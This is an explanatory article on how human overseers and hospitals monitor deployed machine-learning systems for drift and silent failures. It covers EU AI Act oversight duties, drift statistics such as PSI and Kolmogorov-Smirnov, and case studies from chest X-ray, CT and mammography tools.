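# How human overseers monitor an AI system for anomalies and unexpected performance

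## What an overseer can check, and at which stage

Monitoring an AI system means collecting and analysing data from it while people use it, to find out whether it still works as expected. The organisation that builds the system (its provider) or the one that uses it (its deployer) may assign an overseer, a person who watches the system and intervenes when it goes wrong. Monitoring is needed even after pre-release testing because a model learns from past data, and after release hospitals buy new scanners, job applicants change how they write their CVs, and providers ship updates. Ordinary software monitoring will catch a crashed server or a slow response, but it can miss a model that stays online and returns well-formed answers while the answers get worse. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources,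 calls this kind of fault a silent failure.

### One scan through the system

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its framework of human oversight with a tool that looks for bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans. The example is detailed enough to follow a single scan from the scanner to the archive, though it is not a study of a particular hospital.

The preprocessing stage covers collecting, checking and transforming data before they reach the model. For example, when a radiographer scans a patient who has come to the emergency department after a fall, the scanner produces a series of image slices, along with its own settings and sometimes a little clinical information. Software then brings the slices into a common form and tries to deal with artefacts, such as blur caused by the patient moving. Faults can occur at this stage if the images fail to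 reach the server that runs the tool, or if a new scanning protocol produces slices unlike those the provider used to train the model. These faults may not produce an error message, because a model will usually return a score even for a bad scan.

At the inference stage, the model turns the prepared scan into an output, such as a haemorrhage probability of 0.82. This number is the model's confidence. If it is above a threshold that the provider or the hospital set in advance, the tool flags the scan, moves it up the radiologist's worklist and marks the suspicious region. The radiologist reads the scan and accepts or overrides the flag. Errors at this stage include scoring harmless calcium deposits as blood and scoring real bleeds too low. The confidence may also be poorly calibrated, meaning that it doesn't match the share of outputs that prove right.

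The scan stays in the system's records with its score, the model version and the radiologist's report. The model management stage, which covers versioning, releasing, comparing, retraining, rolling back and retiring models, draws on these records. Months later, the provider may use this scan and several thousand others to compare a new version of the model with the old one.

Naveed and colleagues divide the system differently, into five layers: preprocessing, inference, a layer for AI agents that plan and use tools, the computing infrastructure, and the surrounding application and business. They put versioning under inference and treat retraining as a response to a fault. Keeping model management separate makes some sense for an overseer, because it involves comparing different models or time periods, which a single scan cannot do.

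### Six checks

Six monitoring activities cover much of what can go wrong along this path. They differ in which stage they check and whether they need labels. A label is the true outcome used to check a prediction. For the CT tool, it is whether the patient was actually bleeding. Several of the activities also need reference data, which comes from a period when the deployer accepted the system's performance.

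| Monitoring activity | Stage | Question it answers | Needs labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality and input drift | Preprocessing | Are the incoming data complete and well formed, and do they still resemble the reference data? | No |
| Low confidence | Inference | Which cases is the model unsure about? | Not to pick out the cases; yes to test whether the confidence is calibrated |
| Output drift | Inference | Has the spread of scores, or the share of cases that raise an alert, changed? | No |
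| Imbalanced performance | Inference, with causes often in preprocessing | Does the system err more for some classes of case or groups of people? | Yes for error rates; no for comparing alert rates |
| Version comparison | Model management, using outputs from inference | Does the new version do at least as well as the old one on the same cases? | Yes for accuracy; no for counting disagreements |
| Retraining triggers | Model management, using signals from the other two stages | Is there enough evidence of decline to consider retraining? | Yes if the trigger is a fall in accuracy; no if it is drift |

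The table lists the stage at which an overseer would measure a fault, which may not be the stage where the fault began. For example, an analyst finds imbalanced performance at the inference stage, by splitting the model's outputs by age, sex, scanner or hospital site. The cause may still lie in an earlier stage, for instance if one site treats older patients and its older scanner produces noisier images. The remedy may then be to fix the preprocessing or replace the model.

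Version comparison also spans two stages. The evidence comes from inference, where both versions run on the same scans, and the decision to release is made in model management. A retraining trigger, a rule that the organisation sets in advance for when to consider a new model, is similar because it relies entirely on numbers from the other checks. Input drift monitoring also belongs partly to model management, because somebody has to choose the reference data and replace them when the model changes. Otherwise, the monitor will keep comparing today's scans with an outdated period.

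### Drift, and the wait for labels

A little notation makes the types of drift easier to keep apart. Let X stand for the inputs, meaning the prepared scan and whatever information comes with it, and let Y stand for the true outcome, bleeding or no bleeding. P(X) is the distribution of inputs, or roughly how often each kind of scan turns up. P(Y|X) is the probability of each outcome given a particular input. Together they describe the cases that the system meets:

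P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

Input drift is a change in P(X). For example, the hospital replaces a scanner or starts taking transfers from a trauma centre, and the mix of scans no longer matches the reference data. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the relationship between an input and its correct label. If the department decides to count small, old bleeds that it used to ignore, two identical scans showing such a bleed would carry different labels before and after the decision. Output drift is a change in P(f(X)), the distribution of scores or decisions from the model f.

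As long as f stays fixed, P(f(X)) depends only on P(X). Concept drift on its own therefore changes neither the inputs nor the scores, and no check that works without labels can find it. If the inputs match the reference data but the scores have moved, the overseer should suspect the system itself, for example an unannounced update, a changed setting, or a bug between the model and the worklist. This inference is less reliable for images, because a monitor compares summaries of the scans, such as brightness or slice thickness, and a summary can miss what changed. Input drift is not always harmful, since a model may work well with the new scanner.

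Naveed and colleagues found that input drift and output drift were among the properties their sources monitored most often, while only two of the 94 sources monitored concept drift. Part of this gap is probably due to naming, since a team that tracks accuracy against labels will see the loss of accuracy that concept drift causes, even if it doesn't use the term. But tracking accuracy this way is difficult because it requires labels.

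In an invented example, a hospital scans 1,000 heads a month, of which 100 show bleeding. The AI tool catches 90 of the bleeds and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 900 scans, or 45, so it raises 135 alerts. Next month it raises 178. The number of bleeds may have risen to 150, in which case the tool would catch 135, wrongly flag about 43 of the other 850 scans, and be working as well as before. Or the number of bleeds may be unchanged and false alarms may have nearly doubled, from 45 to 88. The alert count is the same in both cases, so an overseer can tell them apart only with labels that record which scans show bleeding.

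Naveed and colleagues write that labels for deployed systems arrive late, never arrive, or disappear because someone acted on the prediction. The CT tool gets a label fairly quickly, since a radiologist's report follows soon after the scan. But the radiologist has usually seen the tool's flag before writing the report, so the report is not an independent check. Firmer evidence, from surgery or a follow-up scan, comes days or weeks later and only for some patients. A bleed that both the tool and the radiologist missed may never be recorded. The problem is worse for some other systems. A recruiter never learns how rejected applicants would have done in the job. If a system warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and a doctor then treats the patient successfully, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

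Estimating accuracy also takes time because it requires enough labelled cases. With 100 bleeds a month and a true detection rate of 90 per cent, the monthly estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and chance alone would produce 85 or fewer detections in about one month in fourteen. An overseer who sees 85 cannot yet tell whether the model is failing or the drop is due to chance. For a group of patients that accounts for ten of those bleeds, the standard error is 9.5 points, and collecting 100 cases takes ten months. Differences in performance between groups are therefore slow to detect, even when labels arrive promptly.

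When labels are missing or late, overseers usually monitor a proxy, a measure that is available immediately and tends to change with accuracy, such as the rate at which radiologists override the system's flag. Of the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 15 report missing or late labels as a problem and eight offer some remedy, mostly proxies. The review lists how far to trust a proxy as an open problem, and settling it for a given system seems to require at least some labels.

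### From a signal to a response

A drift score has no effect unless someone responds to it. Naveed and colleagues break monitoring into six steps: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. The invented hospital, where alerts jumped from 135 to 178, can follow these steps in order.

Before any of this happened, somebody had to define what the monitor would track. That meant choosing the metric (here, alerts as a share of scans), the rules that the data must satisfy, the reference data and the threshold at which the monitor acts. The same 178 alerts are an anomaly if the threshold is 15 per cent of scans, but not if it is 20 per cent. The observe step collects the evidence, so the software has to log each scan, score, version and decision as it occurs. The first judgement about whether anything is wrong comes in the detect step, from a statistical test, a measure of distance between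 two distributions, a fixed rule or a simple comparison with the threshold.

Next the monitor has to notify someone, either by sending an alert to a named person or by putting the figure on a dashboard, where it stays until somebody looks. In the analyse step, people find out what the signal means. At the hospital they might split the alerts by scanner and time of day, reread a sample of the flagged scans, and check whether the provider released an update that month. If the extra alerts all come from one scanner after a change of protocol, that change is probably the cause. The last step is the response, which in this scheme has to change something about the system, so an alert alone does not count. The hospital might have the data feed repaired, the threshold changed, the earlier version restored, or the model retrained, or it might restrict the tool to the other scanners for a while.

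Software does most of the detecting and alerting in the systems that the review covers, while people still do much of the defining and analysing. The most commonly reported problems also involve the human steps: 31 sources report difficulty tracing a symptom to the component that caused it, and 30 report gaps in skills and unclear responsibility. By contrast, twice as many sources offer some help with measuring drift (18) as report it as a problem (9). These are counts of publications, many of them websites that sell monitoring tools, so they are better evidence of where effort goes than of what works. Only nine of the 78 sources that present a tool or method evaluated it in live use.

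There is some disagreement about how much of the response to automate. The appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight*, an engineering guide to the European rules, would limit automation mainly to collecting metrics and supporting information, and would leave interpretation, decision and intervention to people. Some systems already automate more than this. The review by Naveed and colleagues includes systems that retrain themselves, and filters that block a language model's output without human approval. A filter that has milliseconds to act can't wait for a person. Automatic retraining seems harder to justify, because a model that retrains on data from a faulty scanner will learn the fault.

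### Who does which check

No single person at the hospital could do all of this, so Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight looks at many cases over days or weeks and changes the system, or the way people use it, to prevent future harm. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. They apply these layers to the head CT tool roughly as follows.

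| Layer | Who | What they watch | How often | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Radiologists reporting the scans | The flag, score and marked region for the scan in hand, and any conflict with their own reading | Continuously, case by case | Override or ignore the output, seek a second opinion, escalate |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, imaging leads, safety and quality teams, system designers | Alert rates, patterns of error, clusters of overrides, IT tickets, processing times | Weekly or monthly, and after an incident or update | Recalibrate, retrain, restrict or suspend the tool |
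| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, reports of harm, use outside the approved purpose | At periodic audits, and after a serious incident | Order retraining, restrict or withdraw approval |

The six checks fall mostly into the first two layers. A reporting radiologist can act on low confidence in a particular scan and can see that an image is too blurred to trust, but would struggle to notice output drift. Someone who reads 20 scans in a shift would expect 2.7 flags before the jump at the invented hospital and 3.6 after it, which is too small a difference to notice in a day. Output drift, input drift and imbalanced performance therefore go to the people in the systemic layer, who see the totals. Version comparison and retraining triggers also belong there. For those two, the provider's designers will normally hold the models and test data,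 and the hospital's safety team has to decide whether to accept what the designers propose. Compliance staff would not usually run any of the six checks, but they check that others ran them and kept the results.

Gaube and colleagues list among the failures of systemic oversight that totals can hide clinically important errors, and that people get used to small deviations until they look normal. A radiologist who keeps overriding the tool on one type of post-operative scan may know about a fault long before it shows up in any monthly figure. Overseers in one layer need a way to report such faults to another, and in the framework such a report can itself be an intervention. The layers describe roles, so one radiologist may use the tool, oversee it in real time and file the report that starts a systemic review.

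The framework sets out the conditions overseers need to act on a signal. The information must reach them in time, and they must notice it among everything else on the screen and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority and skill to intervene, and the intervention must be feasible under the circumstances. Assigning more people does not automatically help. When Gaube and colleagues applied the same template to a hiring system with two formally designated overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

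### The duty in European law

The European Union's 2024 AI Act makes part of this a legal obligation for high-risk systems. Paragraph 4(a) of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand their capacities and limitations and monitor their operation, with the aim of "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". The provider may build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The wording does not mention drift, calibration or retraining, and it gives no numbers.

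According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the instructions for use, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system while it runs and look after its input data. They must also keep its logs for at least six months and report risks and incidents to the provider and the authorities. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the article's limit on the input data duty, which applies only to the extent that the deployer controls the data. A hospital that chooses its own scanning protocols has that control, while a firm that sends text to a hosted model may control only the text. Article 72 requires providers to have a system and a plan for monitoring performance after the product reaches the market, and this monitoring is supposed to use what deployers observe.

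As of December 2026, none of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force by the end of July, postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. For high-risk systems under Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The amendments also change the requirements for monitoring products after they reach the market, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, so providers may need to review plans they drafted under the original text.

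An organisation with a duty to detect anomalies still has to work out which anomalies to look for, how often to look and what to do about them. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, tried to specify these things for one kind of system. They worked with the development and compliance teams of a bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, on a hypothetical recruitment tool in which a language model from another company reads CVs, scores applicants and produces a shortlist. Their toolkit breaks the Act's technical requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions, and Article 14(4)(a) accounts for six of them.

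The first two of the six questions are whether the overseers have had training or documentation, including on how to recognise unsuitable input data, and how much they need to know about AI. The third and fourth are which anomalies somebody must report to them and by what route. The fifth is what corrective interventions follow an anomaly or a failed test, at every point from data processing to the final output. The last is how often monitoring takes place and how that frequency ensures timely detection. For a recruitment tool, an answer might be a weekly comparison of shortlisting rates between language groups, with a pause on new shortlists if the gap passes a stated limit. A company that fills 20 to 30 posts a year would need a different answer, because a week of its data would show almost nothing.

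Related questions on the Act's logging rules cover details that the clause leaves out: the numerical threshold at which an event counts as a risk, the criteria that separate an immediate alert from an entry in a periodic report, and whether a logged risk should freeze new decisions until a person has reviewed them. Others, on the provider's plan under Article 72, cover how the plan detects drift and how its findings lead to correction. Punzi and colleagues leave the answers to the organisation, and they have not yet tested whether the toolkit improves monitoring. They also point out that the bank would be legally responsible for the tool, while the company behind the language model need only give it high-level documentation. Good questions cannot close this gap. If that company changes the model, the bank may first learn of it through unexplained output drift.

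Organisations that look for a standard to fill in the answers will not find much. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on the subject in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers, and the resulting document, NIST AI 800-4, by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, records repeated requests for guidance on methods. It sorts monitoring into six categories:

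- functionality, or whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational, or whether its infrastructure gives consistent service
- human factors, which concern the quality of its outputs and its transparency to the people who use it
- security against attacks and misuse
- compliance with laws and directives
- large-scale impacts, or whether it promotes human flourishing

The six checks on the CT tool fall mainly under functionality. Rao and colleagues observe that practitioners in this category worry less about what to monitor than about which methods and tools to use, while in compliance they worry more about what to monitor. Some of the uncertainty is about what to do after detection, and one workshop participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

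## Checking incoming data: chest X-ray models when COVID-19 arrived

An overseer can look for anomalies first in the data going into the model. Checks at the preprocessing stage need no labels and can run before the model returns a score. Some are simple rules that each record or batch must satisfy. Others compare recent data with reference data. Researchers in Ontario tested whether a monitor of this second kind would have detected the arrival of COVID-19 in a stream of chest X-rays.

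### Rules for incoming data

A schema is a written description of the fields a record should have, the type of value each field should hold and the values it allows. Software compares incoming records with the schema and usually with some further rules. The faults in this table are invented examples.

| Rule | What it requires | A fault it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Every expected field is there, with the right type and an allowed value | A software update writes the X-ray view as "postero-anterior" where the model expects "PA" |
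| Missing values | The share of empty fields stays below a set level | Patient age disappears from half the records |
| Range | Numbers lie between plausible bounds | A patient is 190 years old |
| Units | Values use the unit that the model expects | A laboratory switches its glucose results from mmol/L to mg/dL |
| Freshness | Data arrive on time and in the usual volume | No images reach the model's server after midnight |

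A range rule will also catch a unit error if the conversion factor is large. A glucose level in mg/dL is 18 times the same level in mmol/L, so a normal reading recorded in the wrong unit falls far outside the expected range. But if someone records a weight of 150 pounds as 150 kilograms, the value is still plausible, and the mistake becomes visible only when many weights shift in the same direction.

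The order of the steps also matters. Some models cannot accept an empty field, so the software fills it with a default value, and *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*, a paper on Amazon's validation tool, warns that a poorly chosen default can change the predictions. If the software enters 50 for every missing age, a missing-value rule that runs afterwards will not detect them.

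Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe checks of this kind at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group whose radiologists use 17 algorithms built in-house. The team gets an alert when an unfamiliar scanner model appears, or when a number falls outside the range seen before. A simpler check, a weekly count of how often each algorithm ran, revealed two faults. An algorithm that maps nerve fibres in MRI scans had stopped running because someone had changed the image description that the routing software used to select scans. A prostate algorithm had also stopped running after a change in the technical architecture, and the team retired it because another model already did the same job.

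A third fault took longer to trace. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing on some CT scans, and each failure looked unique to the staff who reported it. When the team pooled the cases at an annual review, they found that many came from new photon-counting scanners. The failures were caused by the large images and thin slices that these scanners often produce, not by the scanner type itself, since the algorithm could process some of their scans. The team therefore stopped sending the algorithm images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or slices thinner than 0.5 mm. If somebody had known to write a range rule on image size, it could have caught the problem at the first failure.

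Data can also satisfy every rule and still reach the model in the wrong form if the code that prepares live data differs from the code that prepared the training data. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes a product team whose two sets of code formatted a text field differently. One wrote it in lower case and the other put capitals inside the words, so the model treated the same words as different values. The team converted the training data to lower case, and the model improved measurably. An overseer can look for such mismatches by passing the same raw record through both sets of code and comparing the results.

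### Measuring input drift

Even if every record passes the rules, the mix of cases may have changed. Suppose 40 per cent of the patients in a hospital's reference data are under 40, 40 per cent are aged 40 to 64, and 20 per cent are 65 or over. In this month's data, the shares are 30, 40 and 30 per cent.

| Age band | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to PSI | Cumulative reference | Cumulative current | Gap |
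|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.029 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 40 to 64 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 65 and over | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.041 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The population stability index (PSI) comes from banking, where analysts use it to check whether today's loan applicants still resemble the ones behind a credit-scoring model. With q for the reference share of a band and p for its current share, the formula is

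PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

The youngest band contributes (0.30 − 0.40) × ln(0.30 / 0.40), or 0.029, and the three bands together give a PSI of about 0.07. By one rule of thumb, a PSI under 0.1 means no substantial change, and 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) traces this rule to a textbook by Lewis. Some monitoring teams use a single threshold of 0.2. The PSI in the example is below all of these thresholds.

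The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test starts from cumulative shares, meaning the proportion of patients at or below each age. Its statistic D is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

Here D is 0.10. The test then asks whether chance could produce a gap that large between two samples from the same population. For samples of n and m cases, the threshold at the 5 per cent level is about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m). That comes to 0.19 with 100 patients in each sample and 0.06 with 1,000 in each. The same shift in age therefore raises an alarm in the larger samples and not in the smaller ones. (The formula assumes a continuous measurement. With only three bands the test is more cautious than 5 per cent.)

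This dependence remains when the PSI threshold is fixed because, as du Pisanie and colleagues explain, the PSI that chance alone would produce also depends on the sample size and the number of bands. With three bands and two samples of 100, chance pushes the PSI above roughly 0.12 in one comparison out of 20. With two samples of 1,000, chance pushes it above 0.012 equally often. A PSI of 0.07 is therefore unremarkable with samples of 100 but well beyond chance with samples of 1,000, though the rule of thumb treats both cases alike.

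The problem is worst with many bands and few cases. If ten bands describe 50 cases and the reference data are plentiful, the PSI will average about 0.18 when nothing has changed, close to the common threshold of 0.2. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) reports a simulation of 30 days of monitoring on a public income dataset with 14 input features and no drift. The PSI monitor, with ten bands and a threshold of 0.2, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day and on 29 days with 100. With 250 or more cases a day, it almost never did.

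Singh's Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 at every sample size. That rate looks too low, because a 5 per cent test on even a single feature should average 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. With 14 independent features, at least one would give a false alarm on about half of all days. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests and makes real shifts harder to detect. Singh's results are identical with and without the correction, so the software may have applied it in both runs. The PSI result doesn't depend on the correction and agrees with the arithmetic.

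Very large samples cause the opposite problem. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of two samples of 100,000 bank customers in which the share of men rises from 50 to 50.5 per cent. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detects this change, with a p-value of 0.15 per cent, although it is too small to matter to most bankers. The researchers suggest measuring the size of a change in ways that don't depend on sample size. One measure is the overlap between the two distributions, which is 90 per cent for the hospital's age bands. Another is the average standardised change across bands, and they recommend treating anything above 0.1 as practically significant. The age shift scores 0.13, which makes it notable by this measure but not substantial by PSI, so a team that chooses its measure after seeing the data can get the answer it prefers.

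### The Ontario X-rays

Even a small X-ray image of 224 × 224 pixels contains about 50,000 values, and a single pixel means very little on its own. A monitor therefore reduces each image to a shorter list of numbers and compares the lists.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used three drift detectors in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. The first used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images and rebuild them, to turn each X-ray into 512 numbers. The second used the diagnostic model's scores for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. Comparing these scores strictly measures output drift, but while the model stays the same, its scores can drift only if the inputs do. The third detector combined the 512 numbers with the 14 scores.

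All three detectors used a test called maximum mean discrepancy. It measures the distance between the averages of two sets of lists, after transforming the lists so that the averages also reflect differences in spread and shape. To check whether the distance is larger than chance would produce, the software pools the two sets, then repeatedly splits the pool at random and recalculates the distance. The p-value is the share of these random splits that give a distance at least as large as the original.

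Kore and colleagues used 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 adults, taken between January 2016 and December 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital group in Mississauga. They fine-tuned a public model on 10,000 X-rays from early 2016. Labels came from software that reads the radiologists' reports. To simulate monitoring, they repeatedly compared 500 X-rays from one 30-day window with 500 from a later one, leaving a 30-day gap between the windows.

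COVID-19 changed the incoming X-rays from March 2020. Hazy patches in both lungs, previously uncommon, became much more frequent, and fewer patients came in with other diseases. The combined detector flagged the arrival of the disease and the end of the first wave, both with a delay. Kore and colleagues plot COVID-19 results only for this detector, so the pandemic data cannot show whether the image features or the model's scores picked up the change.

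The model's performance stayed roughly level throughout. Kore and colleagues measured it mainly by AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, averaged over the findings. They conclude that tracking overall performance is a poor way to detect drift. I agree, but the steady AUROC is also weak evidence that the model worked well on the new data. AUROC does not change merely because positive cases become more common, and none of the 14 findings was COVID-19, so failing to recognise the disease could not lower the model's score.

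The pandemic is also an easy test of a monitor's usefulness, because the radiologists could see both changes themselves. Kore and colleagues therefore created less obvious shifts by replacing part of a 4,000-image sample with patients from a single group. The combined detector picked up the shift when they replaced 5 per cent of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35, raising that group's share from 6 to about 11 per cent. For patients over 65, they had to replace 30 per cent, raising the share from 62 to about 73 per cent. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. Rarity does not account for it, since the detectors picked up extra inpatients, the largest patient class, more readily than extra outpatients. They warn that a monitor like this may miss changes that affect some groups of patients.

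In these experiments, the detector that used only the model's scores did nearly as well as the combined one. This is convenient for hospitals, which can log the scores without running a second neural network.

Detecting a shift depended heavily on sample size. When the researchers replaced 40 per cent of the sample with X-rays of men, 4,000 images were enough to detect the change. With 500 images, the p-value stayed at 0.1 or above however large the shift was. COVID-19 was detectable with 500, presumably because it changed the images far more than a larger share of men did. The Mississauga hospitals produced about 4,000 usable X-rays a month over the five years, so a hospital with a tenth of that volume would need ten months to collect 4,000.

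### Later work on image monitors

Researchers have since tried other ways of comparing images. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, reports experiments by Koch and colleagues in which classifier-based tests consistently outperformed the alternatives. These tests train a second model to tell old images from new ones and raise an alarm if it succeeds. In Singh's simulation, a simple version detected only large shifts, so the advantage probably depends on the classifier and the data. Control charts are another option, used in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*.

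In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026), Badea, Rotaru and colleagues altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including changes to brightness, blur and rotation, and ran two public diagnostic models on them. A monitor of the models' internal image features raised an alarm in 97 per cent of cases, and a monitor of their outputs did so in 52 per cent. Both monitors rarely gave false alarms on unaltered images.

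They then changed the internal features only in directions that the model's final layer ignores, so the outputs stayed the same. The feature monitor raised an alarm in all six of these trials, and the output monitor raised none. The feature monitor had correctly detected a change, but one that could not affect any diagnosis.

Whether an alarm predicted a loss of performance depended on the type of loss. Shifts in the average predicted probabilities best predicted a worse Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. One of the feature measures best predicted a fall in AUROC. Badea and colleagues conclude that a feature alarm justifies checking how the images were acquired and prepared, but that human review, recalibration or a return to an earlier version requires evidence of harm.

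The alterations were artificial, and both models fell short of the minimum accuracy the researchers had set beforehand. Two other models that met a separate minimum showed the same difference between feature and output alarms, which makes it less likely that poor models caused the result.

### Whether drift means harm

A monitor is meant to warn of falling accuracy before the labels arrive. In *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022) directly tested whether drift gives such a warning. They monitored three models that forecast sales of individual products at individual locations. The true sales figures were available a week later, so the researchers could compare each day's drift with the errors that followed.

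Every Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was highly significant, but forecast accuracy barely changed. The large sample sizes explain much of this. Even the smallest of the three datasets had 332,000 cases in each sample, which puts the threshold for significance at a gap of only 0.0033. On one day the gap between the predictions at training and in use was 0.065, about 20 times the threshold, yet the two curves looked much the same and the forecasts were as good as before. With fewer than about 900 cases in each sample, the same gap would not have raised an alarm.

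The study covers at most a few weeks of March 2022 for each model, and no model got worse in that time. It therefore shows that significant drift can be harmless, but it could not show whether drift would precede a real decline. Eck and colleagues say that the models' good performance limited their ability to test this.

In other cases, drift and a loss of accuracy occurred together. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* tested a model that checks the position of feeding tubes in X-rays by switching suddenly to images from a different equipment manufacturer or from patients of a different age. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected the shifts, and the model's accuracy fell. *CheXstray* (2022) simulated drift for a chest X-ray model and found that a drift measure combining several kinds of data broadly agreed with the model's accuracy. Both studies introduced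 the shifts on purpose, and abrupt shifts of that kind are more likely to reduce accuracy than the day-to-day movement of sales data.

Clalit, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model with 48 inputs to identify patients at risk of hospital admission. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that the model's input monitor detected a shift in one blood test, lactate dehydrogenase, in mid-2023. The laboratories had switched to a new test kit in March, which changed the measurements although the patient population had not changed. Analysts ran the model with and without a correction for the kit. Without the correction, after 18 months nearly 10 per cent of patients would have had a risk score off by more than 0.1 percentage points, and about 1 per cent by more than one percentage point. The effect was small because the model gives this test little weight. The same change in a more influential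 input could have altered which patients nurses called first.

Harm can also occur without input drift. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) used 1.37 million loans to simulate pure concept drift, and none of the label-free measures changed at all. Something similar may happen to a model that predicts missed appointments at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, which *A global log for medical AI* also covers. The model's AUROC of 0.646 fell by as much as 0.084 during severe weather. If the booking data contain nothing about the weather, a check on those data would find nothing unusual on such a day.

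### What to look at after an alarm

The case for drift monitoring does not require every shift to be harmful. Kore and colleagues argue that where labels are slow or expensive, a hospital can use an alarm to decide when to obtain them. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) applies the same idea in a two-step procedure that tests for a shift in the data and, if it finds one, tests for a loss of performance. Some newer tests are designed to respond only to harmful shifts. With ordinary tests, it is sensible to treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, as long as alarms are rare enough for somebody to investigate them. A monitor like Singh's PSI on 50 cases a day would use up the staff time available for investigations within a week.

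An investigation can start with the cheapest explanations:

1. **The data feed.** Check the number of records, missing fields, units and default values, and whether the preparation code still matches the code from training. A fault here calls for a repair, and the model may be fine.
2. **The input that moved, and the date.** Split the data by site, scanner and patient group, and compare the timing with purchases, updates and changes of protocol. Technicians and laboratory staff often know the answer, as at the Mayo Clinic. This step should also separate a change in the patients from a change in how someone measures them, which PSI cannot do.
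3. **The model's scores.** Find out whether they moved too. If the cause is a known change in measurement, run the model with and without a correction, as Clalit did, and count how many decisions would differ.
4. **A fresh sample of labels.** Measure performance on recent cases, separately for each finding and for the groups that grew. In Kore and colleagues' experiments, averages over all findings hid changes in individual ones.
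5. **The way the sample is drawn.** Suppose a tool gives false alerts for 10 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women. The overall rate is 11 per cent if nine patients in ten are men, and 19 per cent if nine in ten are women. A team that goes on labelling 90 men and 10 women each month will keep reporting 11 per cent.

If performance has held up and the new mix of cases is likely to last, the deployer can adopt recent data as the new reference. Keeping the old reference can hide new faults. In Solozobov's loan data, which span 11 years, ordinary change over time eventually drove the combined alarm score, measured against a fixed reference, to its maximum, so a new fault could not raise it further.

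## Watching how often the system raises an alert: mammography and sepsis

An overseer can look for output drift at the inference stage using only a log of the model's scores and alerts. The log gives the alert rate (alerts as a share of cases) and the distribution of the scores. These are the easiest signals to get, because they need no labels and exist as soon as the model has run. A hospital can calculate them even if the provider keeps the model secret. In breast screening, the share of women that an AI tool would recall for further tests is known the same day, whereas a missed cancer may not come to light until it causes symptoms or until the woman's next appointment, which in the UK is three years later.

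### A software upgrade in Scottish breast screening

Mia, a commercial AI tool from Kheiron Medical Technologies, reads mammograms and gives each woman a score between 0 and 1. Researchers in Aberdeen ran it on 55,916 screens from the north-east of Scotland, taken from April 2016 to March 2019. Kheiron had not evaluated Mia on this model of mammography machine before. The screening service, where two people read each mammogram, had recalled 5.0 per cent of the women. At the threshold Kheiron had set in advance, 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7 per cent.

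Kheiron used a sample of the local screens to calculate a new threshold of 0.2938. When the researchers plotted Mia's monthly recall rate at this threshold, they saw a sudden jump on each of four machines, at different dates. Information stored with the images showed that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia itself had not changed, but its monthly recall rate was between 8.3 and 13.2 per cent with the machines' old software and between 23.8 and 38.6 per cent with the new.

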